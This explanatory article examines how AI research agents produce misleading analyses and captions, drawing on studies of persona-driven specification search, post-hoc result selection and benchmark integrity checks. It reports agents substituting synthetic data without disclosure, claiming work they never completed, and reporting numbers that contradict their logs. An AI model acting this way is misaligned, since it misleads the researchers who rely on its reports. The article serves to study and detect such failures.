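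Selection also exaggerates real effects. Each estimate is the true correlation plus an error that depends on who was in the sample, and the largest estimate usually has a positive error. If all 20 true correlations were 0.10, the largest estimate would average about 0.23. In a new sample of 200 people, the estimate for that same outcome would average 0.10.

Plotting only significant results also inflates the plotted estimate, even with one outcome. With a true correlation of 0.10, the estimate passes the significance threshold of 0.14 in about 29% of samples, and the estimates that pass average 0.18. The confidence band does not show this inflation, because the script centres it on the inflated line and calculates its width as if only one analysis had been run.

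An agent can have this problem even if it runs only one test. Suppose it notices that a few people exercise for 25 hours a week, drops them, and runs one regression. If the data had looked different, it might have kept those people or taken logarithms instead. The p-value is valid only if the agent would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the phrase "the garden of forking paths" for the many defensible choices in an analysis, each of which can change the result. "P-hacking" usually means deliberately trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value.

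### Agents with opposing beliefs

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, but AI agents can log every one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used such logs to observe how a preferred conclusion shapes an analysis. They chose four questions on which published findings conflict: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

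For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief. One described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other described one who wants looser laws and thinks the opposite. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round they fitted ten specifications (complete sets of analytical choices, such as the outcome, sample and control variables) and could use earlier results to decide what to try next. Each agent then picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. With 20 agents per persona, this produced 160 reports.

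Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration had positive effects on support for welfare, and those with the anti-immigration persona tended to report negative ones. Their estimates of the change in support for a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by an average of 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap was 0.028 among 42 human research teams with known views who had analysed the same data. The agents still produced a gap of 0.008 on a copy of the dataset in which the immigration figures were shuffled between countries and years so that no real relationship remained.

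The two groups of agents differed much more in certainty than the human teams did. Their test statistics were 5.7 standard errors apart on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Agents also split by persona on the other three questions.

In the first round of the logged runs, agents with opposing personas got almost identical average results. Their averages moved apart over the next nine rounds. The gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report, because they tended to pick a specification that suited their persona better than their round-ten average did. Two agents with opposite personas began with simple regressions that gave small negative estimates, and each responded in a way that would look reasonable in a paper. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote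 that differences between countries were probably distorting the estimates and that it would adjust for them next.

Miao and colleagues then added 20 agents with no stated belief and pooled every specification on the immigration question. A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the roughly 6,000 specifications for serious errors, and 4,392 passed. The median effect was −0.0017, and 71% of the estimates were negative. The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. A statistical model could predict the sign of a result well from the specification's choices alone, ranking a random positive result above a random negative one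 92% of the time.

Reviewers who saw only a summary of the final analysis passed most of the reports. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160, after another agent had repaired some of the statistical methods, and the results above come from those 137. People with PhD-level statistical training also checked 40 reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them. The human reviewers agreed only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so "no serious errors" is a looser standard than it sounds.

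Besides stating a belief, the personas included the instruction "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and each round began with a reminder of that perspective. The task also required the agent to try 100 specifications and select one. The experiment shows how far results can move when an agent has a preference and searches many specifications, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary prompts. Two earlier studies that Miao and colleagues cite found only modest shifts when a prompt hinted at a direction without asking for p-hacking.

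### How unusual is the reported analysis?

Miao and colleagues propose a number to accompany the p-value. A p-value asks how extreme a result would be over fresh samples with the analysis held fixed. Their "m-value" asks how extreme it is over other defensible analyses with the data held fixed. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

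$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}$$

Suppose an agent ran 1,000 defensible analyses of exercise and sleep and 15 of them gave a correlation of 0.20 or more. The m-value of the exercise result would be 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03, so its caption would describe an unusually favourable analysis.

The test statistics for the middle 95% of the immigration specifications ranged from −5.3 (a highly significant negative effect) to 2.9 (a significant positive one). The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. A caption that gave only the confidence interval would leave out most of the uncertainty. More respondents would narrow each confidence interval, but the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving would still measure different things.

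The researchers also compared 897 specifications from the human teams with this distribution. If people had picked at random from the same set of analyses, 5% of their specifications would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible. But about 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried, so some may be unusual because the human analyst had a better idea. An m-value also depends on which agents and prompts produced the comparison set. That dependence seems small here, since 93% of the classifications at 0.05 stayed the same when the researchers rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4.

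### Choosing a test and labelling the data

The choice of statistical test is another fork. In the tumour example from the previous section, an agent could have written an accurate caption for either the straight-line fit or the rank-based test. P-Bench, the source of that example, covers 17 categories of method, and no category makes up more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always running the same test. (Jiacheng Miao and James Zou worked on both the *Fisher-R1* study, which introduced P-Bench, and the persona experiment.)

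In the *Fisher-R1* study, Miao and colleagues examined one attempt by their smaller trained model at each task. The model failed the stricter standard, which requires a roughly correct p-value, 213 times. In 78 of these failures, the largest group, it chose the wrong method or set up the statistical model or study design incorrectly. In another 65, it mishandled flaws in the data. The researchers found no case in which it made all the right choices but miscalculated the p-value.

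The same agent can also choose differently each time it runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the correct verdict in 46.8% of attempts on the harder tasks, but at least one of its three attempts was correct on 69.7% of those tasks. Part of that difference comes from attempts that gave no readable answer and were counted as wrong. The rest comes from tasks where the agent reached both verdicts from the same data. A user who prefers one verdict can rerun the agent until it gives that verdict. P-Bench gives agents one hypothesis at a time, so it can't show whether they correct for multiple tests.

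Choices made before the analysis starts can also change the result. Suppose the 200 adults had kept sleep diaries, and the agent asked a language model to label each diary "slept well" or "slept badly". A different model or a reworded prompt would change some of the labels, and therefore the correlation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for any case where such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether intentionally or not.

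Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from human labels.

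The larger models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, while guessing would be wrong about 62% of the time. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. Even when the conclusion and the direction of the effect were right, its estimated size was off by between 41% and 77% on average. No style of prompt was reliably more accurate, although rewording a prompt could flip an individual result.

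A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing which model and prompt to use for labeling. Among the hypotheses for which human labels showed no difference, 94.4% had at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. The plot and caption would still accurately describe the labels the researcher chose.

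These percentages need two qualifications. The newest proprietary models tested were versions of GPT-4o, which is now old. Baumann and colleagues also counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of p = 0.05 from the result based on human labels, so some errors reflect tiny changes in the estimate. Error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold.

### Selection inside two research systems

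In the examples above, an agent or its user makes the selection, but some research systems have a selection step in their own code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. The task was to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

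Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set for fitting a model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that they use once at the end. Luo and colleagues looked for four ways a system could make its results look better than they should.

The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets to test its method on. The researchers gave the datasets random names and shuffled their order, so the only clue to difficulty was the best previous score listed beside each one. When The AI Scientist v2 could see those scores, 47% of its picks came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

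To check for data leakage (here, training on the test data), the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that hadn't trained on the test data could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data, but in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data of its own. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in 2 of its 20 runs and did not disclose them in its papers. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't disclose them either. Without that disclosure, readers wouldn't know that the reported accuracy was measured on different data.

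To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave AI systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then mislabelled test examples so that one measure came out lower, to see whether a system would leave it out. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 clearly favoured the higher measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when it was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it left out the colour measure, which was the lower one, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and replaced both with something else in 16.

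The clearest failure was post-hoc selection, or choosing what to report after seeing the test results. Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave this component five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A component that followed normal practice would have kept choosing the same experiment.

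| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The best experiment's test score is inflated in the same way as the largest of 20 correlations, even if the paper reports it exactly as the code printed it. This happens even when the experiments are runs of one method that differ only in their random starting points. If their scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 points above the method's average. A bar chart comparing that run with a single baseline run would show an improvement that may not exist.

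### Do people do the same?

Human researchers select results too, and the evidence above doesn't suggest that agents are more biased. The human teams had a larger gap in effect estimates than the agents did, and their significant results were more concentrated at the extremes. Automation mainly reduces the time, money and skill the search requires. Miao and colleagues report that a run of 100 specifications in the persona experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. All 60 runs behind the immigration distribution cost about $100. Searching that many analyses by hand takes statistical training, coding skill and patience, which used to limit most searches. A user can now repeat the search until it returns the desired answer, and the agent will supply a sensible rationale for the specification that produced it.

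Automation also makes the search among analyses easier to see, if someone keeps the logs. Luo and colleagues asked an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's work) to identify which of 200 projects involved post-hoc selection, half of which did. Using only the papers, the judge was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time and caught 67% of the real cases, up from 32%. It still wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without post-hoc selection, so a person would have to check its flags.

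Logs can't be used to determine which of the recorded analyses were reasonable, and the human reviewers in the persona experiment often disagreed about that. A log also covers only the runs that someone chooses to submit. A user can run an agent ten times and submit only the folder with the best result, which may be complete and honest but contains no trace of the other nine runs. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results, was a response to the same problem in research done by people.

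## Captions written from code and logs

An agent can write a false caption even if it runs one sensible analysis and keeps every result, because the model that writes the caption often hasn't seen the figure. It works from the plotting script, the run's log, or a summary that it or another model wrote earlier.

The plotting script is the best source for some claims in a caption, such as which column is on which axis, whether the code took a logarithm, and which formula produced the edges of a band. But a script that plots sleep scores against exercise would be identical whether the scores rose, fell or stayed flat as exercise increased. The script's author (here, usually a model) writes the title, axis labels and legend before the code runs, and Python prints them without checking them against the data. A title such as "Sleep improves with exercise" is therefore evidence only of what the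 author expected.

A log comes from the run itself, so its numbers are real, but they may be poorly labelled. Suppose the exercise agent printed the correlation for everyone, then for women, then for men. The log would contain 0.20, 0.27 and 0.13 on neighbouring lines, and a caption about all 200 adults could easily give 0.27 instead of 0.20. A summary is easier to read, but any mistake in it passes into the caption, and the caption writer can't restore what the summary left out.

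### A script with a plausible caption

Suppose the 200 adults also answered a question about whether their partner snores. The agent plots average sleep scores at four levels of exercise:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("survey.csv").dropna()
df["group"] = pd.cut(df["exercise_hours"], [0, 2, 4, 6, 8])
g = df.groupby("group")["sleep_score"].agg(["mean", "std"])

x = [1, 3, 5, 7]
plt.plot(x, g["mean"])
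plt.fill_between(x, g["mean"] - g["std"], g["mean"] + g["std"],
                 alpha=0.3, label="95% CI")
plt.xlabel("Exercise (hours per week)")
plt.ylabel("Mean sleep score")
plt.title("Sleep improves with exercise (n = 200)")
plt.legend()
plt.savefig("figure_2.png")
```

A model that read only this script could reasonably write the caption "Mean sleep score improves with weekly exercise in 200 adults. Shading shows the 95% confidence interval." Everything in it has some support in the script, but the sample size, the label for the shaded band and the direction of the effect are wrong.

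The sample size is wrong because two steps remove people. In pandas, the Python table library, `dropna()` deletes every row with a blank in any column, and 38 people who live alone left the snoring question blank. That leaves 162. The second line sorts people into groups, but by default each group excludes its lower edge, so people who do no exercise have no group. People who do more than eight hours also have no group. The third line leaves out everyone without a group. If 30 of the remaining people do no exercise and 4 do more than eight hours, the plot shows 128 people. None of these steps raises an error or prints how many rows it removed.

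The band shows one standard deviation of individual scores, but the legend calls it a 95% confidence interval. If the standard deviation is 10 points and each group has 32 people, the band extends 10 points either side of the line, while a real confidence interval would extend about 3.6, so the wrong label makes the averages look less certain than they are. The same mistake makes the averages look too certain when a plot averages only a handful of runs, as in many machine-learning papers. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 times as wide as a one-standard-deviation band.

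The direction depends on the data. Suppose people who never exercise have an average sleep score of 60 and everyone else averages about 68, however much they exercise. Sleep would then improve with exercise in the full dataset. But the script removes the people who never exercise, and the four plotted averages are 68, 69, 67 and 68. No model could discover this flat trend by reading the script, because the averages aren't in it. The agent could find both the missing people and the flat trend by adding `"count"` to the list in the third line of the script and printing the table.

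### Labels, failed runs and old captions

Labels often become wrong when someone edits the code. For example, an agent may switch from plotting means to medians after deciding that a few extreme scores are distorting the averages. The computation and the axis label are on different lines, so the label can still read "Mean sleep score". A caption writer who trusts the label will name the wrong statistic.

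Failed runs cause a similar mismatch. A script might plan ten runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and then average whichever result files exist. If one run crashes, the average covers nine, but the script still contains the number ten. In a case Alfaqeeh and colleagues give from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that asks agents for follow-up papers, an agent ran nine seeds but reported ten in its paper. Another paper reported 400 training epochs, or passes through the training data, but the logs recorded 320. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Such errors would be expected in text written from a plan or a configuration file, though the examples don't establish how each one arose.

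A caption can also start out true and become false. Most agents write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the paper's source names an image file and gives the caption as text beside it. Suppose the exercise agent looks at its results and corrects the caption to "Sleep scores vary little with exercise (n = 128)". It then notices that non-exercisers are missing, adds a group for them and reruns the script, which saves the new figure under the old filename. When LaTeX next compiles the paper, it puts the new figure above the old caption. The new figure shows 158 people and a clear jump between those who never exercise and the rest. LaTeX reports no error because it doesn't check captions against images.

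### How The AI Scientist makes its figures

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of a system that wrote papers without any model viewing the plots. A coding assistant called Aider ran each experiment, received the results as text and took notes in the style of a laboratory journal. After the last experiment, it edited a plotting script and wrote a note about what each plot contained. It then wrote the paper section by section from the notes and figures, under instructions to use only real results. It therefore based its descriptions of the plots on the code and the recorded numbers. The automated reviewer that scored the finished paper also read only the text extracted from the PDF.

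The researchers closely examined one of these papers, which tested a change to a diffusion model, a type of model that generates data by gradually removing noise. The numbers in its main table were all correctly rounded and matched the experiment logs. The paper correctly reported that an error measure had fallen by 12.8% on one dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. On another dataset the same measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is worse, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Both values and the size of the change are correct, so comparing the numbers with the logs would not reveal the mistake.

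The paper also called some results "Run 2", a leftover label from the log that would mean nothing to a reader. It stated that the experiments had used V100 graphics processors when they had used H100s, because the agent had no way of identifying the hardware and guessed.

The second version plots from saved measurement files, and a late step writes a single script that draws all the final figures. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt for this step, which tells the model to use the existing data files and not to invent data. According to the programming newsletter codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, the system's published code gives the plotting model summaries of the experiments and the exact path of each data file. The code first removes the headline metrics from the summaries, so the model has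 to write code that loads a result in order to plot it.

This is a good rule because it keeps the model from introducing typing errors into the arrays. codepointer slightly overstates this by suggesting that the model therefore can't alter the numbers, since the same prompt lets it copy single values from the summaries. The rule also protects only what the script draws. The exercise script loads its data from a file too, but it still drops 72 people and misnames the band. Under the default settings, o3-mini writes the plotting code and o1-preview writes the paper, so the model that writes a caption didn't choose what to plot.

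The second version also uses a vision-language model, at two stages. During the experiments, the model checks each plot for problems such as missing legends or misleading displays, and the system sends any plot it flags back for repair. During writing, the model receives a screenshot of each figure with its caption and the passages that mention the figure, and checks whether they agree. The screenshots come from the compiled PDF, so this check could catch a caption that no longer matches a redrawn figure. Lu and colleagues describe the same arrangement in their 2026 paper in *Nature*, with GPT-4o as the vision-language model. They add that the check should ensure that the caption highlights the figure's key takeaways, which requires interpretation as well as accuracy.

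In the second check, the model compares the caption with the picture, without the result files or the plotting script. It might detect that the line in the exercise figure is flat while the caption describes an improvement. It could not detect the other two errors, because the script printed "n = 200" and "95% CI" on the figure, and the caption matches both.

The check can also miss visible errors. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Yamada and colleagues then reviewed that paper themselves and found that one caption misinterpreted the validation loss (the model's error on data held out from training). Another figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming a second, which contradicted the paper's claims. Neither of the two peer reviews they publish mentions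 these errors. This is a single paper from a system built on models that are now old, so it can't show how often such a check fails.

### Results from *Into the Unknown*

*Into the Unknown* gives a much broader picture because its graders compared whole papers with the files behind them. Scientists at US national laboratories chose 15 of their own papers and proposed an unpublished follow-up to each. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, with access to the paper, code and result files, graded each submission four times against a list of criteria. A criterion counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it, and a paper had to pass every integrity criterion to pass the integrity check.

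The judge failed 114 of the 135 papers. *Into the Unknown* sorts the reasons into seven categories, and one paper can have several:

| Reason for failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
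| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The agents differed greatly. Each number below is out of 15 papers:

| Agent | Failed integrity check | Paper and code mismatched | Numbers contradict record | False claims of completed work | Misleading comparisons or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
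| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

A paper fails if it misses even one criterion. If it had to meet only 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 each. The other six agents would still pass on none.

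Most of the failures are mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's verdicts by criterion and found that papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the description and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. The papers failed only 5% of the criteria on selective reporting and 1% of those on hard-coded values.

The low count for misleading comparisons is weak evidence that overclaiming is rare. A judge can check whether the code matches the description by reading both, but whether a correlation of 0.20 is "strong" depends on the standard used, and the files may not show that a result was chosen from many analyses. The counts also come from one judge, and on a sample of 30 papers, a second judge passed twice as many as the first. Because the counts cover whole papers, it is not known how many of the 85 papers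 with contradictory numbers had them in a caption.

Running time did not predict a paper's integrity score once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent wrote the paper and which task it had. Papers that passed the integrity check came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for those that failed, but the slower agents also tended to have lower integrity scores. The difference in running time therefore doesn't show that long runs cause mismatches by leaving messy records.

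The benchmark paper itself contains text that no longer matches its data. In the version of 13 October 2026, the passage on running time wrongly describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with submissions that pass the integrity check. The main results table lists three such agents, and GPT-6 Astra has 11 passes to Sol's 6. The same passage gives Sol the shortest typical run, at 2.9 hours, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra at 1.3. Elsewhere the paper twice refers to 105 submissions instead of 135. Seven agents would produce 105, and the claim about Sol matches the table if GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are removed. The passage also reports a measure of association as −0.302, while the table beside it gives −0.324. The passage's conclusion that longer runs do not go with better papers holds with either set of numbers.

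A caption in the same paper wrongly describes the bottom row of a chart as the number of submissions with at least one of the seven kinds of integrity failure. For GPT-6 Astra that row reads 4, but its entries in the seven categories add up to only 2, so at most 2 submissions could match that description. The row's label, which calls it the number of submissions that fail the integrity check, fits the data better. A reader can find both errors by comparing the words with the numbers next to them, without the underlying files.

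### Real numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand to find out whether the papers' unsupported numbers were mostly fabricated or misattributed. Annotators saw each number in its sentence or table cell, next to the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could search other files. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. They judged that 158 of the remaining 211 came from the right source and 53 did not.

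Therefore, 25% of the sampled numbers have no support. The share across all numbers in these papers is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers oversampled numbers that their automatic checker had matched to a source.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 did occur in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The annotators could not find the other 6 anywhere. After weighting to correct for the oversampling, the wrong-source share is 81%. The errors fell into recurring patterns:

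| Error | What the paper reported | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity (closeness to the target) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline it was competing against |
| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three seeds | The result of a single seed, or the absolute instead of the relative error |
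| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | A version that used a learned encoding of the input |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The error with the baseline's fidelity is particularly damaging because it credits the new method with its competitor's performance. The effect of the single-seed error is less obvious. If the agent wrote "averaged over three seeds" beside one seed's score, readers would trust the score too much, even if it happened to be close to the true average.

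Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and others looked like results of calculations that were never saved. Using only the files, Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not classify any of the numbers as fabricated.

The 81% may overstate how often the agents misplaced real numbers, though, because their files contain so many numbers that an invented value would often match one by chance. To test their checker, the researchers made real values wrong by changing them by seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the altered values still matched some entry in the files, or 72% when the researchers excluded bulk data. An invented number could therefore easily be labelled "wrong source". The 1.57 in the table may be such a coincidence, since it is hard to see why an agent would copy a timer reading into a sentence about circuits. The fidelity of 0.9992 is much better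 evidence of misattribution, because it is the same measure in the same study and belongs to the obvious neighbour. Most of the 47 are probably misplaced real numbers, but the share of invented ones could be larger than the remaining 19%.

The study has other limits. All the papers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The count of correctly sourced numbers may therefore be slightly too high. The researchers also left out whole numbers and numbers with one significant digit, so the sample would have missed a false "n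 = 200" or "ten seeds" in a caption.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into the text directly from result files instead of retyping them, and they expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. Some of the agents in the benchmark already do this, and the second version of The AI Scientist does the same for plotted data. The method would prevent copying errors and update the numbers in a caption whenever the agent reran the analysis. It would not update the surrounding words, so a caption could still describe a correlation as "strong" after the value had changed to 0.02.

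## Captions written from the image

A vision-language model given the finished exercise figure can detect whether the line is flat, unlike a model given only the plotting script. But a plot contains less information than the data behind it, and a model given only the image has to guess the rest.

### What the picture leaves out

Software usually resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these lists together with the words of the prompt. It doesn't receive the data table or the code unless someone supplies them.

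The picture shows values only approximately. If the sleep axis of the scatterplot runs from 40 to 100 over 400 pixels, each pixel covers 0.15 points, and a dot 6 pixels wide covers 0.9 points. If the software halves the height of the image, more of the dots merge and each pixel covers 0.3 points.

A plot can also hide the sample size. If people reported their exercise in whole hours from 0 to 8 and the questionnaire gave scores in steps of 5 from 40 to 95, the plot would have only 108 possible positions. The 200 adults would then appear as at most 108 visible dots, and probably far fewer because many people would share the most common combinations. A dot for ten people looks the same as a dot for one, so the cloud can look more scattered than the data are. The script can reveal the overlap by making the dots semi-transparent or shifting them slightly at random.

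A figure shows how wide a shaded band is, but not what the width means. On the same axis, a band of one standard error would extend about 5 pixels either side of its centre line, and a 95% confidence band about 9. A careful viewer could use the number of people and the scatter of the points to work out which one the script drew, but overlapping dots hide the number of people, and many figures leave out the points altogether. The model will usually have to trust the legend, even if it is wrong, like the one in the earlier plotting script.

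A scatterplot image preserves a good deal of information about the strength of a correlation. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes a simple classifier that judges which of two scatterplot images has the higher correlation, as people did in an earlier experiment, using only summary statistics of the images. It concludes that such statistics can account for how people perceive correlation. A model could therefore learn to tell from the image that a correlation of 0.20 is weaker than one of 0.60.

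### Errors in 2023

The first detailed counts of captioning errors come from models that are now old. For *VisText*, Tang and colleagues trained several small models to write captions for bar, line and area charts. The models that received only an image did worst, scoring 0.07 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions that runs from 0 to 1. Models that received the chart's contents as text scored about 0.32. Tang and colleagues suggest that the image models did badly because their visual components had learned from photographs.

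They then checked 375 statements by hand and sorted the errors into types:

| Error | Example | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Naming vinyl as the most popular music activity when it was festival tickets | 22.9% |
| Direction | Describing sweet corn consumption as rising when it fell | 8.5% |
| Value | Giving a final revenue of about $15 billion when it was about $18 billion | 3.2% |
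| Stability | Describing a retailer's sales growth as "steadily decreasing" when it fluctuated widely | 1.1% |

These statements came from a model that read a text list of the chart's marks and their positions, so the rates are weak evidence about errors of vision. Stability errors, which include wrong descriptions of how fast something changes, occurred in 1.1% of all statements. Only a caption that describes the pace or steadiness of a change can contain one, so the low rate doesn't show that words like "steadily" were nearly always right.

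Huang and colleagues tested six captioning systems, most of which worked directly from images, and found at least one factual error in 82% of 1,187 captions. The rate was 81% for GPT-4V and Bard, the strongest general-purpose vision-language models in the study. Many captions had several sentences, and 52% of all sentences contained an error. GPT-4V and Bard made far fewer errors on charts from the Pew Research Center, which often print the values beside the marks. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two models read printed numbers better than they judged positions against an axis.

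That weakness could help explain magnitude errors, such as the caption that described a gradual fall in midterm turnout as "sharply decreasing". How steep a line looks depends on the axis as well as the data. A fall from 50% to 45% spans one twentieth of the height of an axis running from 0% to 100%, but five sixths of the height of one running from 44% to 50%. A model that judges the slope without reading the axis will call the fall sharp on the second axis.

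### Newer models on ordinary charts

In 2025, models still depended heavily on printed numbers to read charts. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers on charts with and without printed values. On scatterplots, removing the values lowered its accuracy by 14 to 51 percentage points across five kinds of question.

In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025), four models identified trends in 75–80% of cases, slightly above the human average of 70%, but found anomalies in only 25–30%. The models took two tests designed for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on VLAT, a test of ordinary chart reading, with 67.9%. On the other test, which uses misleading charts, no model scored above 30%, while people averaged 39% in an earlier study.

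A year later, *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reported that newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini answered VLAT's question about correlation in a scatterplot correctly every time. That question has only two answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell a correlation of 0.20 from one of 0.60. The models were less reliable on area charts. GPT and Gemini scored 85% and 70% on the trend question about one of them, and GPT never found that chart's extreme value.

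*EncQA* (2025) found that models generally struggled to estimate the strength of a correlation from charts. GPT-4o was an exception on scatterplots, and OpenAI's o1 did best overall.

Longer descriptions have become much more accurate. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe 896 complex charts from scientific papers and used another model to count the wrong statements. The share of correct statements was 95.0% for GPT-5.4, 94.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 87.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73.5% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model. But the 16 descriptions used to validate the grader averaged 59 checkable points each, and at that length an error rate of 5% would leave about three mistakes per description. The grader found 88% of the errors that people had marked, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

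Models have been tested much less on reading error bars. None of VLAT's 12 chart types has them. The closest evidence is the hurricane experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4o recognised that a forecast cone showed uncertainty but still gave higher damage ratings where the cone was wider. An average accuracy of 95% on chart descriptions therefore may not apply to a sentence about a confidence band.

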